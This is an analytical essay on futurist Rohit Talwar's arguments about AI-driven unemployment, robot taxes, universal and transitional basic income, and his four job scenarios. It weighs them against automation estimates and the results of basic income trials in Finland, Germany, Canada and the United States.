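# Rohit Talwar on AI, job loss and basic income

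## Who Rohit Talwar is and his early case for basic income

Rohit Talwar is a British futurist who advises companies, governments and professional bodies on possible futures and how to prepare for them. He founded and runs Fast Future, which does foresight research, publishes books and sells advice. According to *Rohit Talwar*, a profile by Speakers Associates, an agency that sells his talks, he studied electronics and computer science at Keele University and took an MBA at London Business School. He worked on AI research at British Telecom and then at Andersen Consulting. The agency credits him with more than 1,500 talks and workshops in over 70 countries and lists fees in Britain of roughly £10,000 to £35,000. He also co-chairs the UK branch of the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers.

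Many of his books are collections by several writers. The best known of the early ones is *The Future of Business*. *Rohit Talwar*, a 2016 conference biography from the World Government Summit, dates it to June 2015. The e-book service Everand also lists him as lead editor of *Beyond Genuine Stupidity*, a later book on AI.

Talwar uses a few terms throughout his writing on work. Technological unemployment is job loss caused by machines or software taking over paid work. Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test and no duty to work; The Conversation's *Are we ready for robotopia when robots replace the human workforce* uses the phrase "no-strings-attached". Universal basic services (UBS) are essentials such as healthcare, education, transport and power, provided to everyone free or nearly free. Talwar often writes "mincome", short for minimum income,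 as if it meant the same as UBI. The word comes from a Canadian experiment of the 1970s that topped up low incomes and withdrew the money as people earned more, whereas a true UBI pays everyone the same amount whatever they earn.

### From new jobs to lost jobs, 2010 to 2015

Talwar's early work focused on new jobs rather than mass unemployment. *The shape of jobs to come* (Talwar and Hancock, 2010) described work that science and technology might create by 2030. A campaign to interest the British public in science, funded by the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills, commissioned the report, and its brief was job creation. Talwar and Hancock listed 110 future occupations, wrote a "day in the life" for twenty of them and asked about those twenty in an online survey, which drew 486 responses from 58 countries. Of the respondents, 48% expected the "old age wellness manager" to create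 the most jobs. The invitations went out through Fast Future's own contacts, social networks and other futurists' mailing lists, so the percentages show what people interested in the future found plausible rather than measuring demand for labour.

Two details seem odd given his later work. The futurists whom Talwar and Hancock consulted named artificial intelligence among the fields likely to create many jobs. British respondents also picked "virtual lawyer" as the best paid of the twenty roles. A few years later, Talwar wrote about law firms that replace their attorneys with "robolawyers".

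The book *The Future of Business* is little help in dating Talwar's change of view. His own summary of it, reprinted in a blog post of the same name (Diana, 2015), is about how companies might rethink their purpose, strategy and structure, and does not mention unemployment. *Business in an age of disruption*, a review published by BCS, the British professional body for computing, welcomed the book but noted that its 60 contributors do not share a single coherent vision, so the collection is weak evidence of what Talwar, its editor, expected.

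Talwar's clearest early statement of his views is a speech he gave in St Andrews on 6 October 2015 (a date inferred from HR Grapevine's *Today's kids will retire at 100 and work 40 jobs*, 2015) to the Headmasters' and Headmistresses' Conference, which represents leading British independent schools. The fullest account is The Independent's *Children starting school now could work to 100 and have 40 jobs*. Citing unnamed "estimates", Talwar told the heads that between 30 and 80 per cent of existing jobs would disappear within 20 or 30 years, and he raised the prospect of half the population being out of work. He said that eleven-year-olds could expect to live to 120 and might hold 40 jobs across as many as ten careers. City AM reported the same 30 to 80 per cent but gave the horizon as 10 to 20 years, which moves the forecast's latest date from 2045 to 2035.

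The range is also too wide to be of much use, since an economy might cope with 30 per cent over three decades through retraining and ordinary turnover, but would need entirely different institutions at 80 per cent. It is also unclear how a child can expect to have 40 jobs in a society where half the people have none. Part of the explanation may be what Talwar counted as a job, since City AM quoted him on people driving for Uber for part of the day and renting out a spare bedroom on Airbnb.

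He then argued that governments "might have to" embrace basic income. According to The Independent, he cited Manitoba, Utrecht and Namibia as places where a "superdole" guaranteed everyone a minimum income and violence, including domestic violence, had fallen. The examples are weaker than he made them sound. None of the three had adopted a basic income as standing policy. Manitoba's scheme was the 1970s experiment already described, which ended in 1979, though the sociologists David Calnitsky and Pilar Gonalons-Pons later found that violent crime was lower in the town of Dauphin while it ran. In Namibia, a coalition of churches, unions and charities paid a small grant in one settlement, Otjivero-Omitara, in 2008 and 2009, and reported a sharp fall in crime. Utrecht had only announced plans by October 2015. Its trial, for people already on welfare, began in 2018, so it could not have reduced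 violence by the time Talwar spoke.

### The "end of jobs" article

Talwar first discussed the idea at length in *How the end of jobs could liberate future generations*, an article he wrote with Alexandra Whittington, a colleague at Fast Future, for HRZone, a site for personnel managers. The article is undated, but it relies on a figure for teacher recruitment that UNESCO released in October 2016, so they must have finished it then or later. Talwar and Whittington assume that technological unemployment "impacts 80-90% of jobs", which they call the most severe forecast, and ask how most people would then live and what they would do with their time.

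The following scenario is a possible future used to test policies, not a forecast. In 20 years, they write, automation "may" have left too few jobs for the people it displaces. Employment becomes rare and specialised. Governments then have to act, partly so that people can eat, pay rent and study, and partly because companies need customers with money to spend.

The article then argues that existing benefits, such as unemployment pay, rehabilitation and publicly funded training, cover temporary gaps and are designed to get people back into work. If there are no vacancies, requiring claimants to look for a job achieves nothing, and training doesn't lead to one. The safety net would therefore have to become the ordinary way most people meet their essential needs, through a mincome together with transport, electricity, education, sanitation and healthcare.

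The economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs later reached a similar conclusion in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022). Their formal model describes an economy in which increasingly capable machines substitute for workers and push down wages. They found that as income from machines rises and the value of labour falls, it is best to phase out work, starting with people who have both low productivity and low job satisfaction, because they give up least by stopping. Korinek and Juelfs contrast this with welfare systems that push the same people into jobs. The result supports Talwar and Whittington's reasoning about the safety net, but, like their argument, it applies only if machines displace labour on that scale.

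The two futurists also suggest that a mincome set above bare subsistence might foster creativity, problem solving and innovation. They offer no evidence for this, and a common worry at the time was that people who draw status and purpose from paid work would lose both. They respond to that worry by turning to education, asking what would justify compulsory schooling if its purpose is to prepare children for employment and employment has gone. They imagine children spending less of the day in classrooms and more of it exploring their communities. Lawyers would teach civics, scientists would take pupils to run experiments on local waste sites, and learning itself would become the new meaning of "making a living".

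### How extreme the premise was

Talwar and Whittington do not name the forecast behind their figure of 80 to 90 per cent. Connect Speakers Bureau published a second version of the article, which gives the figure as "up to 80%" and attributes it to "regular forecasts" of jobs that could be "impacted or disappear". A job can be impacted without disappearing, for example if software takes over a fifth of a nurse's paperwork and the nurse stays employed.

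The most widely quoted estimate in those years was far lower. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether each of 70 occupations was fully automatable. They then trained a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, using nine measures from a US government database of the abilities that occupations require. The measures covered three things that machines did badly: handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creative thinking, and social skills such as persuasion and care. They counted an occupation as high risk if the model gave it a probability of automation above 70%.

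In a 2016 OECD paper, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk of automation, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. They used Frey and Osborne's probabilities and the same 70% threshold. But where Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same score, Arntz and her colleagues estimated the risk for each person, using an international survey in which workers reported their own tasks. Bookkeeping clerks had scored 98% in the earlier study, yet only about a quarter of them worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. When such tasks are counted, most jobs fall below the threshold.

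Both figures measure technical feasibility, based on what researchers in the early and middle 2010s thought machines could do, before there were systems that could write and hold a conversation. They are not forecasts of unemployment, which also depends on wages, the cost of the machines and whatever new work appears. They were still the serious estimates available to Talwar and Whittington, and the higher one is little more than half of what the article assumes.

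Estimates for poorer countries were higher, but also below 80%. Metafuture, the site of the futurists Sohail Inayatullah and Ivana Milojević, cites 68.9% for India, or 42.6% after allowing for slow adoption, and 56% of salaried workers in five South-East Asian countries. A 2016 commentary by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, cited a much lower World Economic Forum estimate of up to five million jobs lost worldwide in the near term, a tiny share of global employment.

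Specialists also disputed the timing. Fortune (2017) reported Andrew McAfee of MIT calling it "incredibly premature" to think of a post-work world, and his colleague Erik Brynjolfsson saying it was decades off. The futurist Hines (2019), in *Getting Ready for a Post-Work Future*, thought the transition might take decades but argued for starting the policy discussion anyway. Hines's argument is a sounder basis for Talwar's case than the 80 to 90 per cent figure. A government can reasonably plan for an outcome it thinks unlikely if it knows roughly how unlikely the outcome is and what the preparation costs.

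### Teachers, carers and the bill

The article also makes forecasts that imply a good deal of paid work will survive, which is hard to reconcile with its premise. Talwar and Whittington expect rising demand for persuasion, caregiving, emotional intelligence and teaching. They write that AI might handle grading and assessment, but that there was "no adequate concept yet" for automating one-to-one support in the classroom. They also expect new technologies to create businesses whose customers work "in jobs that do not exist yet".

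Others agreed with them about care. *The Future of Skills*, a report summarised by the Oxford Martin School, forecast that about one in ten workers were in occupations likely to grow by 2030, including health care, personal care and social work. However, the report expected this growth in a continuing labour market, and its summary dismissed the idea of robots taking everyone's jobs.

The claim about teaching has held up less well, though Talwar and Whittington hedged it with "yet". By 2023 the education charity Khan Academy had launched Khanmigo, a chatbot that tutors pupils one to one. People are no longer the only ones who can offer one-to-one explanation, but there is still a case for human teachers, because a chatbot does not keep order in a room or notice that a child has stopped eating lunch.

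Their evidence for the demand was UNESCO's statement that the world must recruit almost 70 million teachers to achieve universal primary and secondary education by 2030. They reported the figure correctly, as UNESCO's number in 2016 was about 69 million. Its *Global Report on Teachers* (2024) lowered it to 44 million, more than half of them replacements for teachers who leave. Both figures show how many teachers the goal requires, not how many governments will pay for, and many of the countries with the worst shortages cannot pay for the teachers they need. Even 69 million jobs would have employed only about 2% of the world's workers, far too few if four in five had lost their jobs.

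The largest gap in Talwar and Whittington's case is funding. They don't set a level for the payment, estimate its cost or propose a tax to fund it, and only call for society to "redirect resources" so that everyone has what they need to survive. Even a meagre scheme would be expensive. Britain's basic unemployment benefit in 2016 was £73.10 a week for an adult of 25 or over. Paying that to all of the roughly 52 million adults in Britain would have cost close to £200 billion a year, not counting any free transport or electricity, though the state could have recovered some of it by ending benefits that the payment replaced. Funding would be harder still in their scenario, because income tax and national insurance, which come mostly out of wages, supplied around two-fifths of British government revenue. If most wages disappeared, the money would have to come from whoever owns the machines. Talwar's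 next writings took up one way of getting it, a tax on robots.

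## Robot taxes and four scenarios for jobs, 2017 to 2018

Talwar set out his case for a robot tax in an article in autumn 2017. The article also became the last chapter of *Beyond Genuine Stupidity*, a book he wrote with Steve Wells, Alexandra Whittington, April Koury and Maria Romero, all of Fast Future. The book came out on 27 November 2017. Perlego's e-book listing shows that it contains 26 short articles on what AI might do to society, industries, firms and jobs.

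### Why the authors would not wait

In the book's introduction, Talwar and Romero write that it is far too early to know how far or how fast AI will spread. In *New book explores how to ensure AI has a positive impact*, Gentle quotes Talwar as granting that the direst warnings "may well be overstated in the short term", and Wells as saying that nobody knows how quickly AI might remove jobs. These statements are far more cautious than the premise of 80 to 90 per cent in the "end of jobs" article.

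The authors conclude that governments should start early because they know so little. Talwar gave the fullest version of this reasoning in a later column, which several outlets carried, including Information Age under the title *Preparing for the economic impact of artificial intelligence*. The column is undated, but he calls the book recent and treats 2018 as the present, so he almost certainly wrote it that year. He argues that technology is advancing exponentially and that what seemed years away last week is a breakthrough today. He sees "nothing to be gained from waiting", because governments that wait until job losses are visible across society will face a crisis unprepared.

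Talwar's argument assumes, without stating it, that governments take longer to build a tax or a retraining system than AI takes to remove the jobs. That is plausible, but his conclusion still goes too far. Waiting lets a government learn which jobs disappear and whether others replace them, and taxing automation too early may discourage investment unnecessarily.

However, most of what Talwar and his co-authors want done immediately is cheap. In *Beyond Genuine Stupidity* (London Loves Business, 2018), Talwar, Wells, Whittington, Koury and Helena Calle ask governments to model a range of futures, including extreme ones, and to start with measures that would help in all of them. This is a good argument for preparing, but it does not yet justify a robot tax.

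### What the tax would fall on

The earliest dated version of the tax article, New Business' *Taxing the Robots* (2017), appeared on 23 October without a byline. Diana credited the article to Talwar two weeks later. A longer version, *Should we start taxing robots before we reach unemployment?*, lists Talwar, Wells and Whittington as authors. The New Business version opens by calling it "already clear" that automation will drive up permanent unemployment, while the longer one opens with "not yet clear", lists the unknowns and concludes that "we are pretty clueless".

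The financial reasoning is the same in both. If fewer people work, the state collects less income tax and pays more in benefits. Firms that cut staff are probably making higher profits, so the state should recover the money from them. Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament, had already raised the idea in a draft report in 2016, and the three futurists presented it as something Britain's opposition Labour Party was considering. Bill Gates had also proposed it. Talwar is interested mainly in the revenue, whereas Gates, according to Tax Journal's *Robots, technological change and taxation* (2017), wanted the tax to slow automation as well as to pay for displaced workers.

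The proposed tax varies from text to text. The 2017 article describes robots as property that creates value for the owner, which suggests a levy on the machine. In London Loves Business, the tax is a higher rate on profits from automation. The options in the column include raising corporation tax for everyone, or singling out firms that make large redundancies or invest heavily in technology. The choice matters because a tax on redundancies, for instance, would fall on a failing firm that sheds staff to survive but exempt a new, fully automated one that never hired anybody.

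Talwar, Wells and Whittington give the most detail on a corporation tax that software would calculate for each firm. The tax would depend on the firm's sector, location, number of employees and revenue or profit per employee. A firm could lower its bill by training current and former staff, supporting start-ups or creating work among its suppliers. The authors suggest calculating these credits from Pay As You Earn, the system through which British employers deduct income tax from wages. If a firm's training helped people move to better-paid jobs elsewhere, their later tax payments would show it.

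They cite the precedent of a levy that British drug companies pay on their supplies to the National Health Service. The comparison is loose, since that levy covers one industry with one dominant customer. They also suggest a much more drastic scheme, in which the state divides all public spending among firms and taxpayers in proportion to revenue or income. They admit this could push some firms into a loss.

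London Loves Business also describes two alternatives to a robot tax. One is "deferred redundancy", in which a firm keeps displaced workers on full pay until they find another job. This would protect those workers well, but it would remove the wage saving that pays for the machine and give employers a reason not to hire anyone they might have to keep.

Under "total employment responsibility", a firm whose turnover equals one millionth of GDP must ensure the employment of one millionth of the workforce. In Britain in 2017, GDP was about £2 trillion and some 32 million people were in work, so a firm with a turnover of £2 million would have been responsible for 32 jobs. Across all firms, these duties would add up to more jobs than there are workers, because total turnover is far above GDP. Turnover counts the same value more than once. A baker's sales, for example, include the cost of flour,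 which the miller has already counted. In the column, Talwar bases the duty on a firm's share of GDP instead, which avoids the problem.

Talwar says governments should run computer simulations of the pace of automation and its effect on employment in different countries before adopting any of these measures. Economists would use the results to estimate what various public services and benefits would cost, then compare that with what existing taxes would raise. Governments would test robot taxes against the alternatives only if there were a shortfall.

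### Whether the money would be enough

Levy called the book "evidence-based" in a review titled *Beyond Genuine Stupidity*, but the tax articles give no tax rate, revenue estimate or benefit level. An invented example shows what the simulations would have to determine.

Suppose 100 workers earn 30,000 a year each and pay 30% of it in tax. Machines replace 20 of them. The state loses 180,000 in tax and pays benefits of 12,000 to each of the 20, or 240,000 in total, so it is 420,000 short. The firms save 600,000 in wages and spend 200,000 a year on the machines. Even if the state took their whole gain of 400,000, it would still be 20,000 short. The table compares this with two variations.

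| Per year | Starting case | Machines cost 100,000 | Payment to all 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost income tax | 180,000 | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Payments to people | 240,000 | 240,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Gap in the state's budget | 420,000 | 420,000 | 1,380,000 |
| Firms' gain from automation | 400,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| Balance if the state takes the whole gain | −20,000 | +80,000 | −980,000 |

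For each worker replaced, the state needs 9,000 to replace the lost tax and 12,000 for the benefit, or 21,000 in total. The employer gains 30,000 minus the cost of the machine, so if the machine costs more than 9,000 a year, even a 100% tax on the gain would not raise enough. With machines at 5,000 per worker, or 100,000 in all, a tax of 84% would be enough, but a firm that keeps only 16% of the saving may not bother to automate. Ordinary corporation tax, at Britain's 2017 rate of 19%, would raise only 95,000. UnHerd (2017) carried the same warning, that extra corporation tax from robotics would not make up for lost taxes on labour. The example leaves out new jobs and extra output, which would both help the state.

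The state could use tax to recover much of the extra cost that the table shows for paying everyone. If the 80 people still in work each paid 12,000 more in tax, they would be as well off as before and the gap would return to 420,000, but their tax would rise from 30% to 70% of their salaries. The economist Daron Acemoglu, quoted in Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*, objects to UBI on similar grounds, arguing that governments should avoid paying transfers to the same people whose taxes fund them.

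Quartz estimates that a UBI of $10,000 a year would cost the United States about $3 trillion, or three-quarters of the federal budget. The total is about right, but federal spending had risen to roughly $7 trillion by the 2025 fiscal year, so the share is now a little over two-fifths. In Britain, the standard allowance of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, is about £425 a month in 2026 for a single person aged 25 or over. Paying that to some 55 million adults would cost around £280 billion a year, about a fifth of public spending, before any savings on the benefits it replaced.

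AI might eventually generate profits on that scale. In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Nayebi (2025) used a growth model in which machines take over a widening range of tasks to estimate when AI profits could pay for a UBI worth 11% of GDP. In the United States that is a little over $3 trillion, close to the sum in Quartz. Nayebi found that AI would need to be about five to six times as productive as existing automation. However, Martin Ford, a futurist who supports UBI, told Quartz he fears that unemployment will come before the growth that is supposed to pay for a UBI.

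### Economists' objections and Talwar's replies

Many critics begin with the difficulty of defining a robot. In *A Tax on Robots*, a reissue of a 2017 column, Varoufakis (2024) imagines a farmer, Luke, who replaces his harvester driver, Ken, with a robot. In the Daily Times reprint, Varoufakis asks how to set the tax on the robot. If the tax office uses Ken's old salary, it and Luke will soon disagree about what Ken would be earning now. There is no such salary for a robot that does work no human ever did. It is also hard to explain why Luke should pay tax on the robot but not on the harvester, which displaced far more people.

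Some later proposals try to solve this through the law. Brookings' *Navigating the future of work* argues for giving robots a limited legal personality, partly so that the tax system can cover them. Officials would still have to decide which machines and programs qualify.

Talwar's firm-by-firm tax doesn't need a definition of a robot, because it depends on profits and headcount, but it is open to a different objection. The Institute of Economic Affairs (2018), a British free-market think tank, argued that any workable robot tax would largely duplicate corporation tax and its problems. It preferred to cut taxes on earnings from work. Bruegel (2021), a think tank in Brussels, was also wary of the word "robot" but thought that higher taxes on capital were worth reconsidering to offset falling revenue from labour.

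Economists also worry that a robot tax would discourage investment. Seamans (2017), in *No, Robots Should Not Be Taxed*, argued that firms would buy fewer robots, which would hurt growth and, where robots complement workers, hiring and wages. The economics writer Noah Smith, cited in Bruegel's *Taxing robots*, thought that rich countries were already adopting new technology too slowly. Firms might also move abroad. Talwar, Wells and Whittington concede this, writing that without global agreements countries would compete harder to host multinationals.

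In his Project Syndicate column *Robotization Without Taxation?*, the economist Robert Shiller argued for a moderate robot tax, perhaps a temporary one that only slows disruptive technology, as part of a policy against inequality. In a debate reported by MIT Sloan, Ryan Abbott argued that tax systems already favour machines over people, so a robot tax would correct an existing bias. His opponent, Ryan Avent, replied that automation was not destroying jobs at anywhere near the predicted rate.

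Abbott's point is a good reason to tax labour and capital more evenly, but it doesn't show that the tax would raise much. *When robots proliferate, should protectionism prevail?*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes research that put the efficient tax on robots at between 1% and 3.7% and found that it might not need to rise as automation spreads. At 3.7%, the machines in the invented example would bring in 7,400 towards a gap of 420,000. The researchers were looking for a tax that limits inequality at the least cost to the economy, and their rate is far too low to fund a welfare state, as Talwar wants the tax to do.

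Talwar's main reply to critics is that they offer no better alternative. The 2017 article calls robot taxes "the only clear policy idea that is even being mooted today". This was wrong at the time, because Varoufakis had already proposed a "universal basic dividend", which would give every citizen an equal share of the returns on capital. A Project Syndicate survey from February 2018 lists that idea alongside profit-sharing and wage insurance.

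In a version for the food industry, Talwar also repeats his earlier argument that companies need customers with money to spend. This is a fair point about the economy as a whole, but a firm that pays 100 in tax and gets 100 back in sales recovers only its profit margin on those sales. The argument also supports any tax that funds payments to people, including one unrelated to robots.

His answer on tax avoidance is the weakest. In the 2017 article, he predicts that firms will "inevitably" look for ways to pay less, then suggests that AI might run a system with "no potential for avoidance". Talwar and his colleagues expected no government to introduce robot taxes within two to five years, but thought they could be common in industrial nations by 2030. They expected South Korea, Japan and Singapore to be among the first to adopt them and the United States among the last. He counts South Korea's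 cut in tax breaks for automation as a start, though reducing a tax break is a much smaller step than imposing a tax.

### The four scenarios

In the 2018 column Talwar places the tax within four scenarios but gives them no probabilities. He reports estimates for the next 20 years that range from AI destroying 80 per cent of today's jobs to AI increasing job opportunities by half. He names no sources, and the two figures could both be true, since an economy with 100 jobs could lose 80 of them, create 130 new ones and finish with 150.

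In "The New Boom", firms automate but lay off fewer people than expected. Staff freed from routine work solve problems, develop products and look after customers, and there are new jobs in building, training and monitoring AI. New businesses hire faster than predicted. Governments invest heavily in reskilling adults and widening access to degrees, and neither a UBI nor a robot tax is needed.

"Constant Transition" has three stages of roughly five years each. In the first, governments react slowly, then accept that AI is changing employment. Several try UBI and UBS, simulate ways to fund them, and put money into retraining, schools and new industries. In the second stage, governments introduce UBI and UBS, or higher unemployment benefits, for workers displaced by technology. Robot taxes are the most common source of funds and cover the cost. In the third stage, new firms and sectors create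 plenty of jobs, although many people choose lower pay and more leisure. Tax revenue recovers, so governments reduce the robot taxes and then abolish them.

In "Government Takes Control", companies automate quickly to cut costs. Unemployment rises faster than expected, and governments respond with badly designed robot taxes that most firms manage to minimise. With revenue far short of what they need, a few pioneering states take ownership of the technology. Anyone who develops AI must hand the intellectual property to the government. The government licenses it to companies for a share of their revenue and gives the developers a share too. The rights registered each year go into a fund in which every citizen is a shareholder. The state keeps 30 to 50 per cent of the returns for public services, and citizens divide the rest equally. These dividends gradually replace unemployment benefits, UBI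 and UBS.

Talwar's dividend is close to the one Varoufakis proposed, but it depends on developers handing over their inventions, while Varoufakis would give the public a stake in companies and leave inventions with their owners. Talwar does not explain what would stop developers from keeping their work secret or moving to a country that lets them keep it. Critics see the same weakness in the robot tax.

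The bleakest scenario is "Wild Frontiers". Firms cut staff drastically and tax revenue collapses, but ideology and business opposition block most robot taxes. Some countries try a UBI but soon withdraw it because they cannot afford it. Most reduce or abolish unemployment benefits and cut public services. Some lower the school leaving age to as little as 11 so that children can help support their families, and only full-time workers with at least 20 years of working life ahead of them can get medical treatment. Many poor areas lose water, sanitation and policing, and lawless shanty towns grow up.

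Talwar warns readers against planning only for the scenario they like best or think most likely, and wants governments to identify policies that might work in any of them. His own robot tax does badly by that standard, because it succeeds only in "Constant Transition". It is unnecessary in "The New Boom", firms escape it in "Government Takes Control", and few governments manage to introduce it in "Wild Frontiers". Retraining does better, since governments invest in it in both hopeful scenarios and it is useful with or without a new tax. Talwar does not say what retraining would achieve in the other two scenarios, where people might retrain and still find no vacancies.

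## Basic income during retraining: his view in 2022

Talwar also focuses on retraining in a later column, distributed by the Canadian agency Troy Media, in which he asks whether robots and AI will have taken people's jobs by 2042. The column is undated, but he treats 2042 as 20 years away and mentions an AI system that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in May 2022. So he almost certainly wrote it in the second half of that year or shortly before.

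### The forecast for 2042

Talwar calls it "entirely feasible" that by 2042, if not sooner, researchers will have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, or a superintelligence that surpasses them. He also finds it "highly conceivable" that within 20 years "many organizations" will have shed 70, 80 or even 90% of their staff. He presents both as possibilities and gives no probability for either. The claim about staff cuts is weaker than the premise of the "end of jobs" article, in which 80 to 90% of all jobs were affected, because it covers many organizations rather than the whole economy.

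Talwar suggests that the remaining jobs might need deep creativity, expertise or an understanding of regulation. He also expects people to keep work that depends on dealing with people, such as guiding customers through complicated problems, building partnerships and running projects across several organisations. This list is hard to reconcile with AGI, since a machine that matched people at nearly every cognitive task would presumably be creative and able to interpret regulations too. People might keep such jobs because the law requires a human signature or because customers prefer a person, but Talwar gives neither reason. He has become less confident about care work. He and Whittington had expected demand for caregiving to rise, but here he includes childcare among the activities that roboticists hope to automate.

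Talwar expects competition to drive the job cuts. A firm that promises to keep a certain number of jobs will struggle to do so if its rivals replace more people, and faster. Suppose two insurers each employ 100 claims handlers at £40,000 a year, which costs each of them £4 million. One keeps 20 of them and spends £1 million a year on software, so its costs fall to £1.8 million. It can now cut its prices by a total of £2.2 million and still make the same profit. The other has to match those prices out of its own profits or lose customers.

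This pressure is strongest where customers choose mainly on price, and much weaker in a state school or a public hospital. Lower prices may also attract more customers, so the industry may lose fewer jobs than one would expect from the first insurer's cuts. But Talwar is right that individual employers cannot protect jobs by goodwill alone if their competitors are free to automate.

His evidence for the speed of progress is less reliable. He writes that DeepMind's "Generalist AI Agent" outperforms "its human equivalent" in over 65% of some 600 tasks. The system, Gato, is a single neural network that can play video games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) reports that Gato passed half the expert score on more than 450 of 604 tasks, or about three-quarters, on a scale where random play scores 0% and the expert 100%.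 The experts were specialist AI programs, so passing half the expert score could mean performing only half as well as another program.

Gato had learned by imitating specialist systems, which still beat it at Atari video games. Reed and colleagues report that it reached at least the average human score in 23 of a standard set of 51 Atari games. Gato showed that one network could learn many kinds of task, but Talwar was wrong to say that it already outperformed people at most of them.

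### New industries, the arts and reskilling

Before listing any policies, Talwar asks for a "big conversation" about how technology is changing society's basic assumptions, including the idea that economies must rest on work and wages. He reports one view that very capable machines could make everyone wealthier without anyone having to work, so policy might mainly need to prepare people for almost unlimited leisure. He says few governments want to discuss this, and that in most countries "hope remains the core strategy".

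For the near term, he wants governments to speed up the growth of new industries, encourage people to start businesses and greatly expand support for the arts. Ireland has since tried a version of the last idea, paying 2,000 artists €325 a week in a three-year pilot that began in 2022. The government then committed to a permanent successor.

Talwar expects that adults will need a great deal of retraining for the new jobs. Governments could encourage it with training grants, tax incentives and discounts they negotiate on people's purchases. He also insists that people "have to take responsibility for their own learning". That is hard for someone with a full-time job, children and no savings, so the size of the grants would matter, but he doesn't suggest an amount.

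Talwar does argue that giving up some tax revenue now may cost much less than paying unemployment benefits to far more people later. In the invented robot-tax example, each displaced worker cost the state 21,000 a year in benefits and lost tax. Training grants of 7,000 each would therefore pay for themselves within a year if the training put one trainee in three in work for a year they would otherwise have spent unemployed. Trainees who would have found work anyway don't count toward that third, so his argument depends on how many people find work because of retraining.

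### How a transitional basic income would work

Talwar calls "some form of guaranteed basic income scheme" key to managing the change. He notes that people disagree over whether to means-test it, and predicts that the most widely adopted model will be a "transitional basic income". This would support people while they retrain for a new career, enter a different profession or start a business. The state might add a loan, which people would start repaying once their income reached a certain level.

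Unlike a UBI, this payment would depend on what a person was doing and would presumably stop when retraining ended. It resembles a student grant for adults, and the loan resembles the one English graduates repay. In 2022, graduates on the main type of loan paid 9% of anything they earned above £27,295, so someone earning £37,295 repaid £900 a year. Those who never earned enough repaid nothing, and the government covered the unpaid debt.

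Talwar says versions of basic income were already in use during the pandemic, but this description is loose. Britain's furlough scheme, for instance, paid employees a share of their previous wages and kept them with their employers, while a transitional basic income is meant to help people leave a declining occupation.

Tying the payment to retraining would spare officials from having to establish why someone lost their job, because anyone who was retraining could qualify under Talwar's scheme. An essay from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, raises the problem of how officials could tell a worker displaced by technology from one laid off because business was bad or because they were incompetent. Officials would still have to decide which courses and business plans counted, and people who could not retrain, such as some older workers and full-time carers, would need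 other support.

The scheme's main difficulty is that it assumes there will be jobs after the training, which Talwar and Whittington had doubted in the "end of jobs" article. Trainees who found no work could not repay their loans, and the state would have to keep supporting them, so the payment would no longer be transitional.

AGI could also leave people with jobs that pay too little to live on. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives its author's guess of a one in three chance that this happens within 20 years. The essay adds that people could still live well on dividends, government welfare or charity. On that view, a temporary payment would be enough in the milder futures Talwar considers but not in the most extreme ones.

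### Whether basic income trials succeeded

In the 2018 column, Talwar wrote that small UBI experiments in Canada, Finland and Germany had had "positive results". In 2022 he referred to "successful UBI trials around the world". The 2018 statement was premature. Finland published no results until February 2019. In Germany, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen ("my basic income") had been choosing people by lot and paying each of them €1,000 a month for a year, but Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) say in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* that they have no data on those payments and cannot evaluate them.

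The Canadian province of Ontario started a pilot in 2017 with about 4,000 people on low incomes. A single person could receive up to C$16,989 a year, minus half of anything they earned, so it was a minimum income like Manitoba's rather than a UBI. A new provincial government announced in July 2018 that it would cancel the three-year pilot, and payments stopped in March 2019, before the planned evaluation could measure the effects. Researchers at McMaster University later surveyed 217 former recipients. Most reported better health, and about three-quarters of those who had been working beforehand kept working. However, the respondents were volunteers and the survey had no control group.

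Finland's trial was much stronger. Kela, the social insurance agency that ran it, reports in *Basic income experiment* (2020) that 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 received €560 a month in 2017 and 2018 and kept the money if they found work. Kela chose them at random and did not let them refuse, which avoids the bias of studying volunteers. Because the payment replaced basic unemployment benefit, most recipients gained little money while unemployed. The trial mainly tested the effect of removing conditions and letting people keep more of what they earn.

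Employment barely changed in Finland's basic income experiment. *The Finnish Basic Income experiment failed to produce any sizable short-term employment effects* (2021), a summary by the Finnish economic research institute VATT, puts the first-year gain at 1.5 days of work. The control group worked an average of 49 days, and the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Kela's *Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* reports six extra days in a later one-year period, but the government had meanwhile tightened the rules for unemployment benefits, and the change affected the two groups differently.

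Recipients did report less stress, depression and loneliness, and more confidence in their finances. But fewer than a third of them answered the survey, so their answers are weaker evidence than the employment records.

The German trial that began in 2021 was more generous. Its 107 recipients got €1,200 a month for three years, and the researchers compared them with 1,580 people who did not. All were aged 21 to 40, lived alone at the start and had modest incomes, and none was drawing long-term unemployment benefit. In *Basic Income and Labor Supply*, Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) found no effect on whether people worked and a small rise in enrolment in training or education. Recipients' mental health and life satisfaction also improved, and Bohmann and colleagues found that most of the improvement remained 18 months after the last payment.

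A larger American trial had less encouraging results. It paid $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, while a control group of 2,000 got $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that the payments lowered labour market participation by 4.1 percentage points and cut recipients' work by one to two hours a week. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. Their wellbeing rose in the first year and then fell back to the control group's level.

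Bohmann and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference in wellbeing. American recipients lived in households of three people on average, so each person had less of the money to spend. Germany also has near-universal health insurance and a stronger safety net.

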